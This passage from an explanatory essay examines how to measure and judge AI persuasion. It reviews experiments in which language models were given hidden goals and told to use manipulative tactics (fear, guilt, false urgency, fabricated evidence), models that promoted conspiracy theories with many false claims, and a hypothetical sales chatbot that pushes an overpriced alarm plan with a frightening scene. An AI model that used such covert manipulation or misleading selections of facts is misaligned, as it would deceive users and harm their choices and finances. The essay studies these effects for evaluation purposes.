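The experiment randomly assigned the scene, not the absorption, so only the 8 points and *a* are estimates of cause and effect. Absorption may therefore not have caused three-quarters of the effect. Parents who already worry about burglars may be both more absorbed by the scene and more willing to buy an alarm. If that accounts for 3 of the 4 points in *b*, the true indirect effect is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 points, and the other 6.5 come from something else, such as the reminder about the back door. The observed data would be the same whether the indirect effect was 6 points or 1.5.

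It is also uncertain whether absorption leads people to buy, because someone who has decided to buy may then remember the message as more absorbing. Asking about absorption before the purchase does not solve this, since readers may have decided before either question.

Mediation is even harder to interpret when every variable comes from one questionnaire. *Linking perceived film and television narrative rhythm with audience emotional immersion* (2026) treats transportation as a step between a film's perceived rhythm and viewers' emotional immersion. Its transportation questions cover the sense of entering the story, and its immersion questions cover emotional responses to characters. Transportation by definition includes emotion, so the two scores could rise together partly because they measure overlapping experiences.

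Researchers can reduce the problem of prior differences by measuring people's worries and buying intentions beforehand and adjusting for them. They can also report how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to remove the indirect effect. The most convincing test is to change absorption itself. Green and Brock did this by having some students hunt for difficult words, though this kind of distraction can also affect comprehension. If distraction removes most of a scene's effect but leaves the effect of plain facts intact, absorption becomes a much more plausible explanation.

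### Adapting the measures to a chatbot

Adapting a story questionnaire for chat takes more than changing "reading" to "chatting". Isberner and colleagues reworded four of the six short-form items for video and inserted the names of each film's two most important characters. For a story with only one character, Appel and colleagues suggest replacing the second character item with one about the setting. Neither solution works for the bare alarm message, which has no characters. An item about the man on the stairs would make no sense to people who never read about him, and if only the others answered it, the two groups' totals would not be comparable. An evaluator needs items that fit every version, such as "I could picture the situation the message described."

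The item about wanting to know the ending is also a poor fit, because a sales conversation has no plot to resolve. People could agree with "I was mentally involved in the conversation" just because they enjoyed talking to the chatbot. Busselle and Bilandzic caution that rewording their presence items for other media may change what the items measure. Researchers who adapt a scale, as those in the As-If Machine experiment with language models did, therefore need to recheck its consistency and confirm that it distinguishes between messages that should differ.

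For routine evaluations, a short online procedure is enough:

1. Before the conversation, participants rate how likely they are to buy an alarm, among questions on other subjects.
2. Afterwards, they make a choice that costs them something and answer the first question again.
3. They list their thoughts before seeing any scale that might suggest answers.
4. They rate their fear, the threat, their coping efficacy and a few adapted absorption items.
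5. A random subset answers the main questions again two weeks later.

Asking readers about their choice before asking about fear prevents the fear questions from influencing the choice. Continuous ratings are worth adding when a model has a large, unexplained effect. Bodily recordings are rarely practical. Correa and colleagues ran sessions of two to three hours with three people at a time, so testing 3,100 readers that way would take more than 1,000 sessions.

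Appel and colleagues say their short form is suitable for comparing average responses to different stories, but they are cautious about using it to diagnose a particular person. It therefore could not establish why one mother signed her contract.

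## What experiments with language models show

Researchers have tested the persuasiveness of language models on tens of thousands of people, mostly in conversations about politics. In the largest experiments, models persuaded most when they made the most factual claims, and telling a model to use manipulative tactics often added little. The results give little support to the idea that models persuade mainly by frightening or moving people. One writing tool changed people's views by placing them in a described scene. However, none of these experiments compared a scene with the same facts told without one, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the scene from the effect of the information in it.

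### Manipulative tactics and changed beliefs

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of food supplements, and gave an opinion from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about it. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three sources of information:

- a chatbot with a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics
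- a chatbot with the same kind of goal but no instructions about tactics, which the researchers told not to deceive people or invent misinformation
- a set of cards that also argued for one side

Afterwards, people could act on their opinion, for example by agreeing to sign a petition or by giving up part of their bonus.

The eight tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging an outside group, casting doubt on the user's sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers used an LLM judge to check every reply in the policy conversations for these tactics. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparaging outsiders were the most common. The table shows the results for public policy.

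| | Cards | Chatbot with only a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue rate | Not applicable | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| People not opposed at first whose view became much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| People opposed at first who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated part of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |

"Much stronger" means someone moved at least half the remaining distance to complete agreement with the side the chatbot or cards favoured. Both chatbots changed more beliefs than the cards did. The manipulation instructions more than tripled the cue rate, but none of the differences between the two chatbots' effects on belief or behaviour was statistically significant.

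The results for the other two subjects complicate this finding. In the investment conversations, 49% of people who were not opposed at first came to hold a much stronger view after talking to the chatbot told to manipulate, compared with 42% for the other chatbot. In the supplement conversations, 55% of people who were opposed at first changed sides after talking to the chatbot told to manipulate, compared with 41% for the other. Both differences were significant, so instructions to manipulate can make a model more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure the cue rate for these two subjects because they had validated their judge only on policy conversations. The extra persuasion could have come from the listed tactics or from something else that the instructions changed, such as how hard the model argued.

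In the policy and supplement experiments, participants in India were less likely than participants elsewhere to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action. Measuring only beliefs would therefore have ranked the countries differently from measuring only actions.

Gausen (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that the effect of a persuasive argument depends on who the user is, what they already thought and the context in which they read it. Scoring text therefore cannot replace trials with people.

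### Whether fear backfired

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs if the chatbot had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on their sources of information. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot, but the chatbot chose when to appeal to fear, so the results do not establish that fear backfires. If the chatbot appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting its other arguments, fear would appear in the least successful conversations even if it helped a little. The published results do not test this possibility. Researchers could measure the effect of fear by having the model answer a user's first objection with an appeal to fear in a randomly chosen half of conversations.

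The judge's labels are another problem. The judge was right on 94.8% of a set of clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it matched human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts reviewed a small sample of these hard cases, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the other human raters. An alpha of 0.15 is barely better than chance, though Akbulut and colleagues take the result as a sign that the judge had learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. Mislabelled replies would also tend to make any real association between a tactic and belief change look weaker.

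Even a perfect judge would probably not count the plain-scene alarm message as an appeal to fear, because the definition covers only exaggerated or invented dangers. "Say that a man opens your back door one night" makes no claim about how often this happens. None of the other seven tactics fits the message well either, so a chatbot could send it to every customer and still have a cue rate of zero. The negative association between fear and belief change also concerns replies that a judge considered exaggerated or fabricated, so it is not evidence about the effect of accurately describing a frightening event.

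### A writing aid that supplies the scene

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, came closer to testing situational affect. They built a tool that helps people write a story about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. It works as follows:

1. The user answers questions about their routines and circumstances.
2. A language model writes an opening in which the problem interrupts the user's ordinary day.
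3. The model predicts what would happen next and arranges it into a plot, which the user does not see.
4. The user continues the story. When they pause, the tool suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

In early tests, people typed something like "I was" and objected when the tool added a feeling they did not have. So the researchers barred it from describing users' thoughts or feelings. They also told it to use plain, literal language and to let readers infer emotion from actions and events. These rules resemble the ones that produced the plain-scene message.

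The rules seem to have worked. In stories about a satellite failure, the words most typical of the tool's accepted suggestions included "street", "kitchen" and "nearby", while those most typical of the users' own writing included "worried", "feel" and "panic". The tool supplied much of the situation and the users much of the emotional vocabulary, so counting emotional words in the tool's suggestions would have missed most of the emotion in the finished stories.

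Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two experiments with US adults. In the first, which had 1,007 participants, the main group used the tool to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, which had 894, the main group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted card payments, navigation and phones. In both experiments, one comparison group read a story by an expert on the same general subject, and another used the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much more responses changed in the main group than in each comparison group, in standard deviations with 95% intervals.

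| Outcome | Comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness | Expert's story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) |
| Psychological closeness | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Policy attitudes | Expert's story | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Policy attitudes | Irrelevant writing | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

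The tool made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but its effect on attitudes was much larger for satellites. An effect of 0.54 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 71st percentile. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this is because people had more settled views about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Consistent with this, among people who knew little about science funding, the tool changed attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story did. Among the others, the difference was zero.

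### Closeness and absorption

Psychological closeness is how near an event feels to one's own life. It differs from narrative transportation, or being engrossed in a story, because a story about a distant war can engross readers who don't feel that the war has anything to do with them. When Ashkinaze and colleagues combined both experiments and compared the tool with the experts' stories, closeness explained the change in attitudes better than transportation did. In their mediation analysis, 0.15 standard deviations of the effect went through closeness alone, 0.05 went through closeness and then transportation, and none went through transportation alone.

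This mediation analysis has the usual weakness that the researchers did not randomly assign closeness. The questions about closeness and attitudes also overlap. In the satellite experiment, one closeness item asked whether the issue felt relevant to the person's life, and one attitude item asked how important it was to them personally. This overlap cannot explain the whole effect, because the tool also made people more willing to vote against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security.

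The experiments also suggest that a text can be more moving without feeling closer to the reader's own life. In the first experiment, people said the expert's story, about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, affected them more emotionally than their own stories did (4.57 versus 4.02 on a seven-point scale). But it made science funding feel less relevant to their own lives. Similarly, a parent could find a news report about a burglary in another city very sad without thinking of buying an alarm, whereas the plain-scene message describes the burglar on her own stairs.

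Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the tool only as a whole, so they cannot say whether its success came from the described scene, the personal details or the act of writing. People who accepted more of the tool's suggestions did not feel closer to the issue or change their attitudes more, so the suggestions themselves may not have been the most important part.

New information could also explain some of the effect. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the substantive comments on what had worked were about hidden dependence on satellites. One participant, who had learned this fact from a story, wrote, "I realized that a lot of what I use works on these systems."

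The tool could still work when its details were implausible. The satellite experiment had the larger effect on attitudes, even though 37% of the substantive complaints in it were that the story was hard to believe. One person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In sales, a more common danger might be that personal details make an unlikely event feel likely.

The experiments did not test manipulation. Participants knew the general scenario in advance, wrote most of the story themselves and could reject any suggestion. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone else could leave out the warning and use the tool to make an invented risk feel personal.

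### The case for facts

The strongest evidence against a large role for stories comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues, and randomly assigned one of several instructions to each conversation. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to provide facts and evidence, to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judging and exchange personal experiences.

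Models told to provide facts changed opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. The next-best instruction beat this baseline by 1.4 points, so storytelling trailed facts by at least 0.9 points. Models told to use moral appeals or deep canvassing did significantly worse than the baseline.

The researchers also counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. Instructions that led to more claims usually led to more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The average correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.76, with a very wide interval of 0.05 to 0.99. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point on average.

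Similarly, experiments on elections in the US, Canada and Poland found that chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, as described by Akbulut and colleagues).

These findings are hard to reconcile with the theory that models persuade mainly by telling gripping stories, but they do not show that facts would persuade people more than a story with the same information. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instruction but not the number of claims, and models made the most claims when told to provide facts. The storytelling models may have done worse because they told stories or because they gave people less information. Separating these explanations would require comparing pairs of messages like the plain-scene alarm message and the version that reports the same facts about burglars without characters or a plot.

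A factual claim can also be frightening. A fact-checker could test the claim "Burglars broke into three homes on your street last month," but a parent might find it more alarming than an imaginary man on the stairs. A researcher counting claims would record it as information. The experiments therefore show that models persuade by making many claims, but they don't show that readers stay calm.

A model that makes many factual claims does not necessarily make many true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not seem to explain its persuasiveness. In one test, a Llama model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than the same model told to use real facts. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims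 by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test reveals little about the effect of more extensive fabrication.

### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

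The models wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, the researchers limited a model to replies of human length at human speed. The debaters had also received extra coaching by then, and the model's advantage over them disappeared. The average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

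The limits also lowered people's ratings of the conversation. Ratings of the strength of the model's arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how well the model had understood them fell by about 7. If the model's advantage had come mainly from warmth, the ratings of understanding would probably have fallen more than the others.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. That figure compares group averages, so it doesn't show that the number of claims could predict one person's response. The limits also changed length, speed and number of claims together. When Hackenburg and colleagues put words and claims into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, but an experiment that held length constant and varied only the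 number of claims would be more convincing.

It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people more. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular person. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing them. In the first two cases, people respond to the content of the claims, but in the third they use a mental shortcut, so facts can sometimes persuade people who haven't reasoned about them.

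Some of the results are consistent with people using a shortcut. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. But people may have weighed the claims carefully and still been unable to tell which were false, since they had no easy way to check them during the conversation.

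### Stories and emotional wording against arguments

The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose their own methods, and the category mixes storytelling with listening, so this is weak evidence about how stories compare with facts. All the models in these experiments were instructed to provide information, so the experiments did not test a model that tells stories.

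One result from the Gemini experiments suggests that stories persuade better than arguments or expert opinion. The cards in the supplement experiment were invented reviews, supposedly from members of a focus group, and many were very short stories. One reviewer who had tried a sleeping tablet wrote, "I used to toss and turn for hours". Among people who were not opposed at first, 58% came to hold a much stronger view after reading these reviews, significantly more than the 50% for the chatbot that had only a goal. The share was 47% for the cards in the policy experiment, which gave arguments, and 17% for those in the investment experiment, which gave the views of financial analysts.

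Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more than the other cards did. Comparing topics is a weak test of this, because opinions about a sleeping tablet may be easier to change than opinions about an investment. Gemini's safety training may also have made its responses about health products duller, since participants found them repetitive and less helpful. A better test would give people the same supplement information as either reviews or plain statements.

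People can misjudge what persuades them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a language model and rated its replies. They rated 50% of the replies that used personal stories as persuasive, the highest share for any strategy, compared with 34% of those that used logical appeals. However, asking about sources was the strategy most likely to shift their position. People made a similar mistake about colourful language in the 1988 experiment by Collins and colleagues.

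Experiments have also found little advantage in emotional or exaggerated wording. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it. "Narrative" in the title means only that the explanations were in prose.

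The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, but they did not measurably change the accuracy of people's judgements compared with the prediction alone. Explanations made people follow the model's prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. With 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small differences between the styles. Marusich and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which prompts for emotional messages produced less persuasive text than prompts for logical reasoning.

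These results agree with older research, in which more intense language had almost no effect. They are less informative about situational affect, because a prompt for an "emotional" message can change either the wording or the events described. The exaggerated explanations also described the same student as the neutral ones.

### From opinions to actions

An argument that changes an opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information did less to move people to real political action. When they tested donations in 2026, they therefore gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a more specific strategy, which was to explain with concrete facts what a gift to the charity Save the Children would achieve. The model competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

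Each of the 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to the model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. In the terms of fear-appeal research, the model focused on showing that the remedy works. Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis found this to be the more useful kind of coping statement.

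The donors' reactions are another reason not to treat facts and feelings as alternatives. The researchers had told the model to give facts, but people rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions. They also rated it higher on the six other persuasive qualities in the questionnaire, so the emotion rating may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Still, a factual description of what £1 can do for a hungry child could move a reader without any emotional words.

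Such donations cost participants a pound at most, and participants know that someone is observing them. In the Gemini policy experiment, neither chatbot produced significantly more donations than the cards. The two experiments had different comparison groups, charities and strategies, so the difference in their results does not show that one model is better at raising money.

### Effects outside the experiment

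Most of the effects on opinions fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In 2026, the researchers recontacted everyone from the later experiments, and 2,782 people rated their political opinions again five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

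The conditions that make models persuasive may also be rare in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot. In the 2026 research, the typical conversation with a persuader lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. How many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

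These doubts apply less to a sales chatbot, because its customers start the conversation and already have some interest in the product. The chatbot does not need to keep them discussing tax policy for 15 minutes, and it can take an order as soon as they are convinced. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, for example, the model steered most of its customers to a sponsored book.

Experiments with a single conversation could also miss influence that builds through repeated contact. Gausen reports that, in studies that followed people over time, some sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. People became most attached to models that were moderately relationship-seeking. A customer who talks to the same chatbot every day might come to trust its advice for reasons largely unrelated to the facts or stories in any one reply.

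The fading of persuasive effects is also little help to someone who has already made a commitment. Suppose the plain-scene message persuades a mother to take the Premier plan, and after ten months the conversation no longer influences her opinion of it. She still owes 26 monthly payments of $90, a total of $2,340.

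## When a moving text is manipulative

Suppose a fire service publishes this true story, which is typical of fires at night: "In March, a fire started in a kitchen on Mill Road at two in the morning. A smoke detector in the hall woke the parents, and they carried their sons out through the front door. The detector cost $20. Any brand will do." The story might frighten a parent as much as the plain-scene alarm message does, and it may be the best way to get her to buy a detector. Yet it is hard to see anything wrong with it, because the danger is real, the detector is cheap, and picturing the fire helps her understand the risk in her own house.

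A measure of situational affect records how strongly the events in a text move readers. A high score cannot show that the text is manipulative, because the measure does not record whether readers' feelings fit the facts. An evaluator needs a more precise account of manipulation to judge that, and philosophers disagree about which account is right.

### Four accounts of manipulation

One account is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is difficult to turn into a definition. If "bypassing" means that the target does not deliberate at all, as in popular ideas of subliminal advertising, neither the alarm message nor the fire story is manipulative, because both give a parent something to think about. If it means any influence that is not purely rational, the fire story counts as manipulative, but so do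 graphic pictures of the harm smoking does. Treating emotions as part of reason would avoid classifying the fire story as manipulative, but would leave open which emotional appeals are reasonable.

In a second account, the philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes manipulators as trying to put people into a faulty state of mind. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to facts in proportion to their importance. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is not manipulating the listener. The fire story isn't manipulative either, for the same reason. The alarm message is manipulative if it makes a rare kind of burglary dominate the mother's decision, or if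 the seller deliberately keeps the $30 plan from her.

However, Noggle judges influencers by their own view of what is true and fitting, so by this standard a sincere advertiser with mistaken beliefs does not manipulate anyone. The standard is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no such view. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which an evaluator can apply by comparing the message with burglary figures. In *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), Noggle summarises his later view that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can be a choice against one's own better judgement. A mother makes this kind of mistake if she knows that the $30 plan is the better buy but signs for the $90 one because she cannot stop picturing the man on the stairs.

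The third account focuses on secrecy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. The fire service hides nothing. The mother knows that an alarm company's chatbot is there to sell alarms, but she may not realise that the company told it to push the Premier plan, or that the chatbot described her daughter's room because she had mentioned a daughter.

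Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that people can manipulate someone openly. A father can make his daughter cancel a trip by repeatedly telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. In another example, an expert in online marketing recognises that advertisers are targeting her with baby products, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If manipulation had to stay hidden, it would also stop being manipulation as soon as the victim noticed it.

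Klenk proposes instead that manipulators do not care whether their methods reveal reasons to the target. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this the indifference view and applies it to software without asking what the software intends. A system manipulates people if it has the function of influencing them and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the method it uses. A fire service that chooses the Mill Road story because it shows what a detector does is not manipulating anyone. A shop whose software selects the same story, word for word, only because that story sells the most detectors is manipulating its customers.

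On this view, a model is also manipulative if it presents accurate facts only because facts persuade people best. Many people would find that too broad, and Klenk acknowledges the danger of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative. He also does not assume that all manipulation is wrong, since parents often influence small children without trying to reveal reasons to them.

An evaluator does not have to settle this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that makes people object to an influence and ask whether that feature is a problem. An evaluator can measure several of these features.

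### Whether the events are true and typical

Invented events are the easiest to look for, and removing them can greatly weaken a misleading argument. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model, which argued for or against the theory. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

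| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Belief change after arguments for | Belief change after arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

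Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to raise belief in a theory by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed its ability to lower belief. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. GPT-5.2, which was allowed to invent evidence, mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

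Accuracy did not remove the effect completely. Belief in the theories still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model misled people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. The researchers did not randomly assign people to those conversations. An automated fact-checker rated each claim individually, but a series of true claims can still lead to a false conclusion.

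A single true scene can also mislead. Suppose the alarm chatbot replaces its imaginary intruder with a real one: "In 2019, a man came in by the back door of a house in your town and went upstairs to a girl's room." The sentence is accurate, but a parent who reads it may conclude that such break-ins are common.

Invented figures show how much this matters. If one home in 10,000 has a break-in like this each year, about three in 10,000 will have one during a three-year contract. The Premier plan costs $3,240 over those three years, so even if it stopped every such break-in, customers would pay $10.8 million for each one. If one home in 400 has a night fire each year in which a detector would help, one in 40 will have such a fire in ten years. With a $20 detector that lasts ten years, customers would pay $800 for each fire in which it helps. Both stories could be true and equally frightening,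 but acting on the fear makes much more sense for the detector. An evaluator would also have to count any daytime burglaries the alarm prevents, which the scene does not mention.

A warning about a rare disaster is not necessarily manipulative, because even a rare disaster can justify a cheap precaution. The evaluator also has to decide which events to count. The burglary rate on the mother's street may differ from the rate in her town. If most house fires are small, a story about one that nearly killed a family may be untypical of house fires in general but typical of those in which a detector matters. Checking whether an event is true and typical would also miss a message that accurately describes a common danger and then sells an overpriced remedy.

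### Whether the effect survives disclosure

An evaluator can test whether a message depends on missing information by supplying it before people choose. For the alarm, a notice outside the chat window could give the local rate of such break-ins, mention the $30 plan and the other remedies the message omits, and disclose that the company told the chatbot to sell the Premier plan. The evaluator should include or omit each item at random, because each tests something different. Giving the break-in rate tests whether the scene led people to give a rare event too much weight, and disclosing the company's instruction tests whether hiding the seller's goal affected their choices.

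Some readers of the bare message should also see the notice. Otherwise the evaluator could not tell whether the notice weakened the scene's effect or just made alarms less attractive. The invented figures below show readers' average likelihood of buying, from 0 to 100.

| Product and notice | Message without a scene | Message with a scene | Effect of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, no notice | 20 | 28 | 8 |
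| Alarm, full notice | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Smoke detector, no notice | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Smoke detector, full notice | 46 | 60 | 14 |

In this example, most of the alarm scene's effect depended on what the mother did not know, while the fire story had almost as much effect on informed readers as on uninformed ones. Testing this difference requires a large sample because it is an interaction.

A fall in the effect does not always mean the original message was manipulative. In the 2007 experiment, for example, statistics about hunger may have weakened the appeal of Rokia's story, although widespread hunger is no reason to give a hungry child less. Numbers could distract readers from other fair stories too. A notice about the seller's instructions might make people distrust true statements.

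An effect that persists after disclosure is ambiguous too. The mother may still want the plan because she has good reasons, or because she cannot stop thinking about the man on the stairs. Klenk's marketing expert understood exactly what the advertisers were doing, but their advertisements still affected her. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, also question the assumed connection between knowing about an influence and being able to resist it. Asking readers whether the man on the stairs should affect their choice, and then checking whether he did, would help identify people who acted against their own judgement.

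Disclosure to readers also cannot show whether the chatbot was indifferent to their reasons. Klenk suggests comparing the method a manipulator chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. An evaluator could do this without any readers by giving the chatbot different facts about the customer. If it describes the same intruder to a mother on a street with three recent break-ins and to a mother in a ninth-floor flat with no back door, the customer's actual risk evidently has little influence on the message. But a chatbot might adapt its message to the risk only because that sells more alarms, and this comparison would not reveal its indifference.

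### Whether people stand by the choice and benefit from it

Another approach is to tell buyers afterwards how the chatbot influenced them, and then offer to cancel the purchase free of charge. Asking whether they are satisfied before telling them would not be enough, because someone who enjoys a conversation may not know that it was misleading. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people rated the arguments of the model promoting conspiracies 4.11 out of 5 and those of the model opposing them 3.84. They also said the model promoting conspiracies gave them more new information.

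But a debriefing can itself be very persuasive. After that experiment, the people the model had misled were told what it had done, and a second conversation then corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Cancellations after an alarm debriefing could likewise reflect how persuasive the debriefing was. To check this, the evaluator could give the same debriefing to people who bought the plan after reading the bare message, and compare how many in each group cancel.

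Some manipulated people will also stand by their decisions. *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes a woman whose friend manipulates her into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner. She might well be grateful afterwards. *Autonomy and online manipulation* defends the view that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. A mother who has told her friends about her new alarm may defend the purchase to avoid looking foolish.

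The evaluator should judge separately whether the choice served the buyer, based on the risks and prices at the time and not on whether a burglar later came. The Premier plan costs $2,160 more over three years than an equivalent one, so it is a bad purchase for most customers. *The Hidden Puppet Master* adds that the harm is more serious when the user is vulnerable, the decision is hard to reverse or the system has much more power than the user. A three-year contract is much harder to reverse than the purchase of a detector.

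Testing whether a text benefits its readers would miss manipulation that turns out well, such as a made-up story about a fire on Mill Road that leads people to buy smoke detectors they need.

### Comparing a chatbot with informed discussion

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a different standard for political questions, where people disagree about which choice is best. It compares a model's influence with that of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers measure the participants' opinions before and after. If a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as the poll did, that is some evidence that its influence is legitimate. Researchers can make this comparison without deciding in advance which opinion is correct.

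The researchers took 65 proposals from four US polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, some about the proposals and a control group about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and were not told to persuade. On average, opinions about the proposals tended to move the same way as they had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot does not explain the result.

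In the polls, deliberation narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the gap did not shrink after conversations with models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than a person with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation.

An evaluator could build a similar standard for sales. A group of parents could study local burglary figures, question an alarm company and a consumer adviser, and then decide what to buy. If few of them chose the Premier plan but many of the chatbot's customers did, the evaluator would have a reason to investigate. If most of the parents decided to buy a smoke detector after deliberating, the fire story would meet the standard.

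Agreement with deliberation does not show that a chatbot used fair methods, because, as Hewitt and colleagues accept, a model could move opinions in the same direction by very different means. The invented fire on Mill Road would therefore also pass this test. They also warn that a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll did, and advise against training models to match the polls. Their participants were all American, and experts had to choose what to include in the polls' briefing materials.

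### The test in EU law

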